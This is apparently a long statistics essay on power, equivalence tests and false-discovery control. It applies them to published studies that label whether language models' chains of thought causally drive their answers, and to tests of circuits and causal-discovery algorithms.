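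Suppose corrupting the chain of thought turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, so the true drop in accuracy is 2 percentage points. With 600 questions, the effect term is 0.02 × √600, or about 0.490, and the threshold is 2.58 × 0.2, or about 0.515. Dividing the difference of −0.025 by 0.199 gives −0.13, so the power is Φ(−0.13), or about 45%, and the test misses this effect slightly more often than it finds it. With 204 questions, the same formula gives a power of 12%.

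Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed:

n ≈ ( z √(p + q) + z′ √(p + q − (p − q)²) )² / (p − q)²

where z′ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. In this example n comes to about 1,170, roughly twice the largest task in either study. At α = 0.05 it would be about 780.

The total share of answers that change matters as much as the net change in accuracy. If 6% of answers got worse and 4% got better, accuracy would still fall by 2 points, but the test would need about 2,920 questions. A researcher who plans a study from the expected change in accuracy alone can badly misjudge how many questions it needs. This is also a reason to publish the number of answers that changed in each direction.

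The formula overestimates power for small tasks. With 204 questions, only about eight answers change in this example, too few for the normal approximation to work well. Calculating power from the probabilities of all possible outcomes gives about 9% for the large-sample test and 5% for the exact test. With 600 questions, the figures are 45% and 38%. Kotawala found the same tendency in simulations with 500 questions. Where the formula predicted 80% power, the median was 79% for the large-sample test and 76% for the exact test. In the worst setting, the exact test's power differed from the prediction by about 10 points.

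Power calculators can underestimate the number of questions needed, because most assume that each model answers a separate group of questions. Kotawala gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose correct answers have a correlation of 0.3. At α = 0.05 and 80% power, the paired comparison needs 1,028 questions. Three widely used formulas or programs return 736 per group. A user who then applies the textbook reduction for pairing gets 515, about half the number needed.

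The researchers chose the sample size for most tasks in the two studies. They generated the arithmetic problems themselves and could have made thousands more. For GSM8K, ProofWriter and LogiQA, they drew random samples from larger collections. FOLIO was the only dataset where they used every item in the part they had picked, the 204-item development set. Cost may explain why they didn't use more questions, which would have required more calls to commercial models, but it doesn't explain why they counted FOLIO's graphs the same as the others in the totals.

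### One model, four labels

A graph with two arrows into the answer depends on two tests, and both have to succeed. Suppose that a model really has both arrows, that each effect is the one in the example above, and that the researcher runs one test for each arrow. By our calculation, the model gets these labels:

| Questions | Power of each test | Full connection (correct) | Causal chain | Common cause | Isolation |
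|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 9% | under 1% | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| 600 | 45% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 1,170 | 80% | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

With 600 questions, the correct graph is the least likely of the four possible results, and the graph with no arrows is the most likely. Two teams that each drew their own 600 questions and tested the same model would get the same graph only about a quarter of the time. One team might report that the model reasons, and the other that it justifies an answer it already favours. Even if each test had the conventional 80% power, the graph would be wrong about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of the correct graph, each test would need 89% power, which takes about 1,460 questions.

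These figures again treat the two tests as independent, although chance variation in their shared baseline run tends to push both results in the same direction. Full connection and isolation would therefore be somewhat more common than the table shows, and the two labels with a single arrow somewhat rarer. The 2024 rule would find real effects more often because it uses several tests per arrow.

The randomness in this example comes from the choice of questions. Kotawala treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and points out that otherwise the gap on those items is a fixed number, with nothing to test. Rerunning a fully deterministic model on the same 600 questions would produce the same label every time, but it would not show whether another 600 questions of the same kind would produce that label too.

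### How common low power is

Well before anyone drew these graphs, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned language researchers about this problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined claims of improved accuracy on GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks. For the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. On the smallest, with 147 questions, the average claimed gain was 1.7 points, but the significance test could reliably detect only gains of at least 5.3 points. The researchers estimated that 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

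Card and colleagues work through an example close to the case here, in which two models differ by 2 points on 500 questions and disagree on 10% of them. They put the power at about 25% for α = 0.05, and at nearly 80% with 2,000 questions. For 500 questions, the formula above gives 29% at α = 0.05 and 12% at α = 0.01.

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. In the same example, Card and colleagues estimate that a significant result would overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. On FOLIO, a true effect of 2 points can be significant only if chance raises the measured effect to at least 3.4 points in the large-sample test or 3.9 in the exact one. So whenever the arrow appears, the effect reported beside it is at least 1.7 times the true effect. Someone who checks the result on a task with more examples will probably find a smaller effect, and may attribute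 the drop to a difference between the tasks rather than to sample size.

Larger benchmarks have not solved the problem, because the differences people care about have also shrunk. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five open models on four tasks from a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, the task had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at α = 0.05. These 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none of the gaps above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were also too small to detect by this standard.

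Even with a large test, the choice of significance test can decide whether an edge appears in the graph. Two models differ by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The large-sample McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054, so the difference is significant at α = 0.05 only under the large-sample test.

Questions that share a passage or a subject tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, so they give a test less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In one of Kotawala's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, accounting for related questions raised the number needed from 432 to 13,621, because one model's lead came mostly from particular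 subjects. These calculations may leave out other sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Solomon Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Power figures based on such standard errors are too high.

### More answers per question

Averaging a model's repeated answers to each question can raise power without adding questions. Unlike a human subject, a language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this to separate data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to one question. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but Wang found that this is usually the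 larger of the two in comparisons between pairs of models.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models normally have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result at 0.05 if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the answers reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model attempted the same 500 software problems at successive stages of training. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive stages. The cut-off at α = 0.01 is 2.58, so the edge would appear only after averaging.

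Miller works through an example with 198 questions, almost the size of FOLIO. Under plausible assumptions about how much answers vary, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01, the same assumptions give a reduction from about 16 to about 9 points. Each additional answer helps less than the one before. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

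Both studies of reasoning mostly gave up this advantage. Bao and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, and Fu and colleagues did the same unless a model's developers recommended otherwise. Each question then gives only one result, right or wrong. Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%. At temperature 0 the answer stays right, so the test records no change. If another intervention cuts the probability from 51% to 49% on a question with two options, the test records a change from right to wrong.

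Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, partly for this reason. In one example, a model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the variance within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce the variance between them.

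Some of these experiments could use a better method than repeated sampling. When a model answers with a single word or letter, Miller suggests reading off the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which eliminates prediction noise. Miller limits this to tests without a chain of thought, but in an intervention experiment the chain of thought is already in the prompt and the model only has to add the answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, researchers with access to a model's probabilities could therefore measure how much each edit changes the probability of the correct option, as long as the model answers without further reasoning. A small but consistent shift across 204 questions might then be detectable even if few answers change.

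McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question in each condition, so it does not apply to averages or probabilities. These need a test on the mean difference per question instead. Counting ten answers to each of 204 questions as 2,040 separate items and running McNemar's test on them makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because answers to the same question are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, accounts for this by resampling whole questions together with all their answers. It can also calculate how many questions a planned comparison needs.

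## Why a non-significant result does not show that an edge is absent

When an intervention test is not significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but usually also with real effects that the test had little chance of detecting. On FOLIO, GPT-3.5 answered five fewer of 204 questions correctly when given a wrong hint. The result was not significant at 0.01, so the graph has no arrow from instruction to answer. A 99% confidence interval contains every true effect that a test at α = 0.01 would not reject. Even if those five answers were the only ones that changed, this interval runs from a gain of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy to a drop of 5.2. The missing arrow means only that the interval includes zero.

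A non-significant result is stronger evidence that an edge is absent when the test has more power. Suppose that no effect and a 2-point drop are equally likely before the experiment, with the same rates of change as in the earlier power example. A non-significant result then raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 52% with FOLIO's 204 questions, to 64% with 600 questions, and to 83% with 1,170.

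A missing arrow in a causal graph is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another, so leaving an arrow out because a test was non-significant treats that result as evidence of no effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes it as ordinary practice for researchers to assert independence on the basis of null hypothesis significance tests. In *Incorporating Type II Error Probabilities from Independence Tests into Score-Based Learning*, Brenner and Sontag (2015) use a graph with only two variables to show why wrongly including an edge and wrongly omitting one deserve different treatment. An edge allows the variables to be dependent but does not require it, so data from two unrelated variables do not contradict it. Omitting the edge implies that the variables are independent, which is false whenever they are related.

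### How weak tests favour the causal chain

Researchers usually hope to reject the null hypothesis, and a small sample makes that harder. But one of the two conditions for the favourable label, the causal chain, is that the instruction has no significant effect, and a small sample makes that condition easier to meet.

Suppose a model's chain of thought has an effect large enough for any test to detect, and a wrong hint truly lowers its accuracy by 2 points, as above. The correct label is full connection, but a test with 204 questions has a 91% chance of labeling the model a causal chain. That chance falls to 55% with 600 questions and 20% with 1,170. Because a causal chain is the more favorable label, testing this model more carefully tends to make it look worse.

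The choice of α has the same effect. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the risk of drawing a false arrow but raises the risk of missing a real one. With 600 questions, the chance of the flattering label is 55% at 0.01 and would be about 31% at 0.05.

The published labels fit this pattern. In the headline comparison by Fu and colleagues, seven of the ten graphs for FOLIO, the smallest task, are causal chains, the ideal label, compared with 21 of the 50 graphs for the other tasks. All five reasoning models get this label on FOLIO. The arrow from instruction to answer appears in one of the ten FOLIO graphs and in 22 of the other 50. Hints may matter less on FOLIO for reasons unrelated to its size. Weak tests can also make a model's label worse by missing the arrow from chain of thought to answer and so producing isolation, as may have happened to GPT-4 on this task.

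### Comparing one label with another

Researchers often compare two models by noting that an effect is significant in one and not in the other. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) shows with an example why this is a mistake. One study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first result is significant at 0.05 and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

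Even when two p-values fall far on either side of 0.05, the estimates behind them may not differ significantly. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. These p-values correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

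Fu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the smaller models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on 500 addition questions and 500 multiplication questions. A wrong hint produced 2.2% of the largest possible drop in accuracy on addition and 2.3% on multiplication. Only the effect on multiplication was significant, so the model was classified as a causal chain on addition and as full connection on multiplication.

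To compare two models, a researcher should test the difference between their effects. If both models answered the same questions, the researcher can subtract the second model's change in score from the first's on each question, then test whether the mean of these differences is zero. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the researcher can divide the difference between the two effects by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

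The headline comparison, with 9 causal chains out of 30 for ordinary models and 19 out of 30 for reasoning models, should itself be tested. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01, but it treats the 60 graphs as independent, and they come from only ten models. The ordinary models have 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3 causal chains, and the reasoning models have 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. Of the 252 ways to split these ten counts into two groups of five, eight give a gap at least as large as the published one in either direction, so the p-value is 0.03.

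The evidence for the difference in labels is moderate, although it would not meet the study's own standard of 0.01 for an arrow. The ten models are also not fully independent, because three learned from DeepSeek-R1's output and three share the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The evidence for the more specific claim, that reinforcement learning helps and imitation does not, is much weaker. That claim rests on comparing two models that have five causal chains each with three models that have three each. There are only ten ways to choose two models out of five, so this comparison cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

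### What the effect sizes support

The relative effects in the same paper support narrower conclusions than the labels, and in places different ones.

| Relative effect on accuracy | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted chain of thought: range over six tasks | 0.3% to 95.3% | 8.3% to 72.1% |
| Corrupted chain of thought: mean | 19.4% | 26.1% |
| Wrong hint: range over six tasks | 0.2% to 17.4% | 0% to 1.8% |
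| Wrong hint: mean | 3.9% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 depends on its written steps in every task, and wrong hints barely affect it. GPT-4 depends on its steps very heavily in multiplication, more than DeepSeek-R1 does, and only slightly in most other tasks. Its susceptibility to hints is almost entirely a matter of addition. In the other five tasks, the hint had a relative effect of at most 2.2%. (One of the six tasks differs between the models, because DeepSeek-R1 faced a newer set of word problems.)

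Reinforcement learning increased Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's causal chains from one to four, but the mean relative effect of wrong hints fell only from 7.5% to 5.5%. Hints lost most of their influence on word problems and logic, while their effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4% on addition and from 6.3% to 9.0% on multiplication. The graphs for both arithmetic tasks already had an arrow for this effect, so the increases could not make their labels worse. The effect sizes support the claim that training made the model more resistant to wrong hints on some tasks, but they count against the paper's broader claim that causal relationships improved consistently.

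Counting labels can also hide an improvement. The mean effect of a wrong hint is 5.3% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 2.5% in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, mostly because the effect on addition is 19.7% in the first model and 2.2% in the second. But each model has three causal chains, and Fu and colleagues conclude that imitation training did not change causal structure.

The paper also applies a looser standard to a non-significant result that supports its thesis. Across training checkpoints, the number of causal chains has a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065) with the model's tendency to be misled by irrelevant numbers. The paper calls this "marginally significant" and treats it as robust evidence, although it would have left an arrow with that p-value out of the graph.

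### Testing for a negligible effect

No finite experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. It can show that the effect is smaller than some stated size, and an equivalence test is designed for that purpose. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests:

- The first has the null hypothesis that the effect is −δ or lower.
- The second has the null hypothesis that the effect is +δ or higher.

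If both tests reject at α, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between −δ and +δ. With α = 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because both must reject.

For paired answers, with b and c as in McNemar's test, the estimated effect (c − b)/n has a standard error of

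√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that 4% of answers on FOLIO change under a wrong hint, about eight of the 204, with four changing in each direction. The estimated effect is then zero, the best possible result for showing that the hint does nothing. But the standard error is 1.4 points and the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so even this result cannot show that the true effect is within 2 points of zero.

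If the true effect is zero, the number of questions needed for 80% power at α = 0.05 is approximately

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × s / δ²

where s is the share of answers that change. The first number is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%. The second leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, or 20% in total. With s = 0.04 and δ = 0.02, n comes to about 860, more than four times the size of FOLIO. At α = 0.01 it would be about 1,300, and if 10% of answers changed it would be about 2,140 at α = 0.05. If the hint truly lowered accuracy by 1 point, showing that the drop is under 2 points would take nearly 2,500 questions, because the effect would be closer to the edge of the margin.

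The formula can also be solved for δ, to find the smallest margin that each task could establish with 80% power.

| Task | Questions | Margin if 4% of answers change | Margin if 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 204 | 4.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Addition, Multiplication, GSM8K | 500 | 2.6 points | 4.1 points |
| ProofWriter, LogiQA | 600 | 2.4 points | 3.8 points |

### Choosing the margin

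The margin has to depend on how the graph will be used, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily pick the smallest margin that passes. If people will rely on the chain of thought to audit a model's answers, the margin should reflect how much outside influence on those answers they could tolerate. It also helps to measure how much accuracy shifts under changes that should not matter, such as rewording the prompt. Putting GPT-3.5's own chain of thought back into the prompt changed its accuracy on addition by 10.8 points, so a 2-point margin may be too small for some of these experiments.

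A margin in percentage points fails when a model gets few answers right. One version of Mistral-7B got five of 500 multiplication problems right. Losing all five would lower its accuracy by 1 point, which is inside a 2-point margin, so the total loss of an ability could pass the test as negligible. A margin relative to baseline accuracy avoids this, but five right answers are too few for any test to show that a change falls within that margin, so the result for such a task is inconclusive.

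### Edge, negligible or undecided

Running both kinds of test on each possible arrow gives one of three results. The arrow is an edge if the ordinary test rejects "no effect", negligible if the equivalence test rejects effects as large as the margin, and undecided if neither test rejects. In a very large study, both tests can reject, which means the effect is real but smaller than the margin. The researcher should decide in advance how to draw that case. It seems reasonable to leave out the arrow and print the effect size in its place.

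The published accuracies are enough to apply this to a few wrong-hint results, with a 2-point margin. Neither study reports how many answers changed in each direction, so some figures are ranges or minimums. Except in the first row, the intervals use the normal approximation, which makes them somewhat too narrow when so few answers change.

| Model and task | Change (points) | Largest drop inside the 90% interval | Published graph | Verdict |
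|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K, correct chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.6 points | No arrow | Negligible |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multiplication | −0.8 | 1.5 to 2.0 points | No arrow | Negligible if few answers changed |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | −1.5 | At least 2.9 points | No arrow | Undecided |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | −2.5 | At least 4.2 points | No arrow | Undecided |
| DeepSeek-R1, Addition | −1.8 | At least 2.8 points | Arrow | Edge |

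The published graphs treat the first four rows alike. In the first row, GPT-3.5 answered all 500 questions correctly with and without the hint, which is evidence that the hint has almost no effect under those conditions. The two FOLIO rows contain no such evidence. GPT-3.5's causal chain on FOLIO therefore depends on the absence of an arrow, which nobody has shown.

An undecided arrow can appear in the graph as a dashed line. A model with one dashed arrow has two possible labels, and the experiment has not distinguished between them. Some causal discovery algorithms likewise allow a test to return no conclusion.

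### Removing an edge only on evidence

The same problem affects graphs learned from associations. A constraint-based algorithm deletes an edge when a test "finds independence", but the test has only failed to find dependence, so weak tests cause the algorithm to delete real edges. Averin and colleagues therefore link the reliability of these algorithms to the power of their tests.

In *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, Malinsky (2024) proposes testing the null hypothesis that the association is at least as large as a threshold the user chooses. The algorithm deletes the edge only if two one-sided tests reject this hypothesis. The significance level then limits the probability of wrongly deleting an edge whose association is at least that large, whereas in the usual procedure it limits the probability of wrongly keeping an edge.

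Suppose we have 100 observations and measure the association between two variables by their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when other variables, in this case two, are held fixed. At α = 0.05, the usual test deletes the edge whenever the measured partial correlation is between about −0.20 and 0.20. If the true value is 0.1, the test deletes the edge 84% of the time. The inverted test with a threshold of 0.1 would keep the edge even if the measured value were exactly zero, because 100 observations are too few to rule out a true value of 0.1. It needs about 274 observations before it can delete any edge.

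The drawback of the inverted procedure is that it produces a denser graph. Suppose the true graph has 30 edges, the usual procedure returns 19, and the inverted one returns 38. Then the usual procedure missed at least 11 real edges, and the inverted one included at least eight false ones.

Whether a missing edge or a false edge is worse depends on how the graph will be used. Malinsky has in mind researchers, for example in epidemiology, who use the graph to decide which variables to adjust for when they estimate a causal effect. If the graph lacks an edge from a common cause, they may leave that variable out and get a biased estimate. A false edge more often leads them to adjust for an unnecessary variable, which widens the confidence interval. A dense graph is usually safer for them. It is less useful to someone who wants to learn which few variables matter, because a smaller share of its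 edges are real.

This advice only partly applies to graphs of reasoning. A cautious researcher would keep the arrow from instruction to answer until the data ruled out a sizeable effect, which removes the bias towards the causal chain. But the same rule would also keep the arrow from chain of thought to answer by default, so a model would get credit for using its reasoning merely because the test was weak. With the three-way verdict, researchers assume neither arrow by default.

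Brenner and Sontag had earlier built a similar idea into algorithms that score whole graphs and pick the best. Such scores normally penalise each additional edge by an amount that does not depend on the strength of the evidence against it. Their score uses the probability that the data would show an association as weak as the observed one if the variables were related with some minimum strength. This probability is in effect the p-value of an inverted test, and the lower it is, the more leaving the edge out improves the score. With little data the probability stays high, so leaving the edge out improves the score only slightly.

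### Circuits inside language models

The direction of a test matters just as much when researchers look inside a model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are its internal components and whose edges carry the output of one component to another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that supposedly performs a particular task. The paper introduces five tests of whether a proposed circuit does so.

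| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are independent of the full model's | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit matters more than removing a random added edge, more than 90% of the time | Not rejected for any edge |
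| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the full model better than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

In the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity, a circuit fails unless there is enough evidence in its favor. Shi and colleagues compare each circuit with 100 random ones, and at α = 0.05 it has to win at least 96 of those comparisons. With fewer than 29 random circuits, no circuit could pass, so too little data leads to failure.

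For the other three tests, too little data leads to a pass. The one called "equivalence" is the reverse of a standard equivalence test, because its null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are equivalent. With ten inputs, a circuit that beat the model on only two of them would pass. This did no harm in the actual experiments, because all four circuits that researchers had found in trained models failed clearly, outscoring the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. For a pass to be evidence of equivalence, the null hypothesis would have to be that the circuit's share of wins lies outside 40% to 60%. A circuit with a true share of one half would then need about 215 inputs for an 80% chance of passing.

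The minimality test examines many edges, so Shi and colleagues divide α by the number of edges tested, a standard precaution against false positives. But a rejection in this test means that the circuit contains an unnecessary edge, so the precaution makes it easier for a large circuit to pass as minimal. They did use 1,000 to 10,000 random edges for comparison, which gives the test a good deal of power.

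The caption of the paper's summary table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the appendix counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass on the independence test. The reported p-values are consistent with the appendix's definition.

The independence test raises the most doubt. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is near zero when two sets of scores are unrelated. The "induction" circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passes with an HSIC of 0.001 and a p-value of 0.669. Two other circuits also have an HSIC of 0.001 but fail, with p-values of 0.01. A fourth fails with an HSIC that rounds to 0.000. These values are not strictly comparable across tasks, but they are not evidence that removing the induction circuit leaves less information behind than removing the others. The induction dataset has only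 40 text sequences, so the circuit may have passed partly because the test had low power.

Shi and colleagues say in their discussion that they did not study the type II error of the equivalence and independence tests. Yet they describe passing these tests as strong evidence for a circuit, which is true only if a bad circuit would have failed them. Inverting the independence test would require a margin for HSIC, and because HSIC has no natural unit, any margin would be harder to defend than two percentage points of accuracy.

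## False edges from many tests and from very large samples

False edges become more likely when an arrow depends on several tests and a single significant result is enough to draw it. If k independent tests each have a false-edge probability of α, the chance that at least one of them produces a false edge is

1 − (1 − α)^k

Bao and colleagues run four tests for the arrow from instruction to answer on four of their six tasks, and two tests on FOLIO and LogiQA. For a model whose answers don't depend on the instruction, independent tests at the 1% level give a 3.9% chance of a false arrow with four tests and 2.0% with two. A false arrow is therefore about twice as likely to keep such a model from being classified as a causal chain on GSM8K, which has four tests, as on FOLIO. Even if the tests are dependent, the chance cannot exceed the number of tests times the significance level, which is 4%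 for four tests.

We count 30 tests in each of the paper's ten tables of results, or 300 in all. If no intervention had any effect, we would still expect about three significant results, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

In the table for GPT-3.5, 17 of the 30 tests are significant. Chance alone would have produced about 0.3, so perhaps 2% of the significant results are false. Missing edges are a larger concern than false ones in this study, because with 600 questions a test at this significance level misses a real 2-point effect about 55% of the time.

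Running several tests per arrow also reduces the chance of missing a real edge. If all four interventions on the instruction had such an effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would detect it 91% of the time, compared with 45% for a single test. That gain seems to justify raising the false-edge risk from 1% to 3.9%. The 2025 study uses only one test for this arrow, which keeps the false-edge risk at 1% but has less power.

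### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. It limits the probability of drawing even one false edge in the graph. With hundreds of tests this is very strict, and many researchers would accept a few false edges if most of the edges they draw are real. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among the edges drawn.

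The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. The researcher chooses a tolerated rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than q × k/m. Every result up to that rank counts as significant. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

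Here are eight invented p-values for eight possible edges, with q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

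Without a correction, α = 0.05 gives six edges. Benjamini–Hochberg gives five, Benjamini–Yekutieli gives four, and Bonferroni, which uses a cut-off of 0.00625 for every test, gives two. Under Benjamini–Yekutieli, the third-smallest p-value is above its own cut-off, but its edge is still kept because the fourth-smallest is below its cut-off.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure provably controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or depend on each other in a particular positive way. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does so under any dependence. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2025) reports that researchers in fields such as genomics rarely use Benjamini–Yekutieli, at least partly because they think it loses too much power. Simulations mostly support their choice, but nobody has proved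 that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate for many realistic kinds of dependence.

Nguyen and Fithian offer an intermediate method for researchers who know which tests are independent of each other. It could suit experiments on language models, where tests on the same task share questions and a baseline run, but tests on different tasks use separate questions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction removes few significant results when many effects are real. All 17 significant results for GPT-3.5 would remain significant even at q = 0.02, because each has a p-value below 0.01 and the cut-off at rank 17 would be 0.02 × 17/30, or about 0.011.

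### Why a stricter level is not always cautious

Correcting for multiple testing makes missing edges more common, just as lowering α does. In the earlier example of a wrong hint that truly lowers a model's score by 2 points, the model is mislabelled a causal chain 55% of the time with 600 questions and α = 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for the 30 tests in one table would raise this to about 87%, and a correction for all 300 tests to about 96%. The corrected study would almost always give this model a label that is wrong and too favourable, even though readers might think it the more careful study.

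The false discovery rate does not reveal this problem, because it is calculated only from the edges in the graph. A graph with no edges has a false discovery rate of zero. When a conclusion depends on absent edges, corrections for multiple testing should also cover the equivalence tests that support their absence.

### False discoveries in learned graphs

False edges are a much bigger problem when a graph has many variables and few real connections. Li and Wang (2009), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the Association/Causality Structure*, give the example of 100 genes, each of which interacts with three others on average. There are 4,950 possible edges and 150 real ones. A method that draws 90% of the real edges and 5% of the absent ones draws 135 real edges and 240 false ones. Although both error rates look respectable on their own, 64% of the edges in its graph are false.

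A correction for multiple testing needs one p-value per edge, but an algorithm that learns a graph from independence tests may test each edge many times. The PC algorithm keeps an edge only if every test rejects independence, whichever other variables the test holds fixed. Li and Wang therefore give each edge the largest of its p-values, so an edge whose tests yield 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 gets 0.03. This is safe because, if the edge is truly absent, its two variables are independent when at least one set of other variables is held fixed. When the algorithm tests that set, the p-value falls below 0.03 at most 3% of the time. The largest p-value is at least as high, so it also falls below 0.03 at most 3% of the time.

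In graphs of reasoning, requiring every test to reject makes false edges rarer and missing edges more common, the opposite of the any-test rule's effect. A real edge that must pass ten independent tests, each with 95% power, does so only about 60% of the time.

Li and Wang's version of PC reapplies a false-discovery procedure to these largest p-values as the search goes on. They prove that the false discovery rate is at or below q, but only in the limit of unlimited data, with a fixed number of variables, faithfulness, and tests whose power approaches 100%. In their simulations with several hundred observations, the rate also stayed below q. The guarantee covers only which variables are joined, not the direction of the arrows.

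Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, in *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016), also compute p-values for individual edges. They take the largest p-value or add several together, depending on how the tests combine to support an edge, and then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. They search with a lenient α of 0.20 and control false discoveries only afterwards. This order makes sense because their proofs require faithfulness and no missed dependences, and a lenient search misses fewer dependences. With finite data, though, no α below 1 guarantees that the search misses none.

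A guarantee about false edges depends on power because PC chooses later tests based on earlier results. If it wrongly deletes a real edge, it may never run the test that would have removed a false one.

The newest method weakens this requirement. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, prove a bound for any sample size:

false discovery rate ≤ (Δ + 1) × α + p

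Here Δ is the largest number of variables directly joined to any one variable. The algorithm first estimates an undirected graph joining the pairs that remain associated when all other variables are held fixed, and p is the probability that this estimate leaves out such a pair. If Δ is 3 and both α and p are 0.01, the bound is 5%. The proof also assumes linear effects, normally distributed noise, no hidden common causes and a very weak form of faithfulness.

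The independence tests need valid p-values but no minimum power. Power does matter in the first step, where weak data make it hard to keep p small. A researcher could avoid this problem by connecting every pair of variables at the start, but with ten variables the algorithm would have to consider 11,520 independence tests.

Jahn and colleagues also count a wrongly directed arrow as an error if it implies a dependence that does not exist. As a result, their method often leaves directions open. Its output can represent many graphs, and the error rate applies to the one closest to the true graph. They tested the method on a light tunnel, a physical test device with 11 variables and a known causal graph. With 10,000 samples, the method still left many directions ambiguous, although interventions on two variables would have resolved most of them.

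### Weighing the two errors

A researcher can choose α by asking which error would do more harm, rather than adopting a conventional value. In Li and Wang's comparison of two diagnoses, a doctor looking for cancer wants to miss very few cases, while a doctor considering a treatment that can cause blindness wants almost no false alarms.

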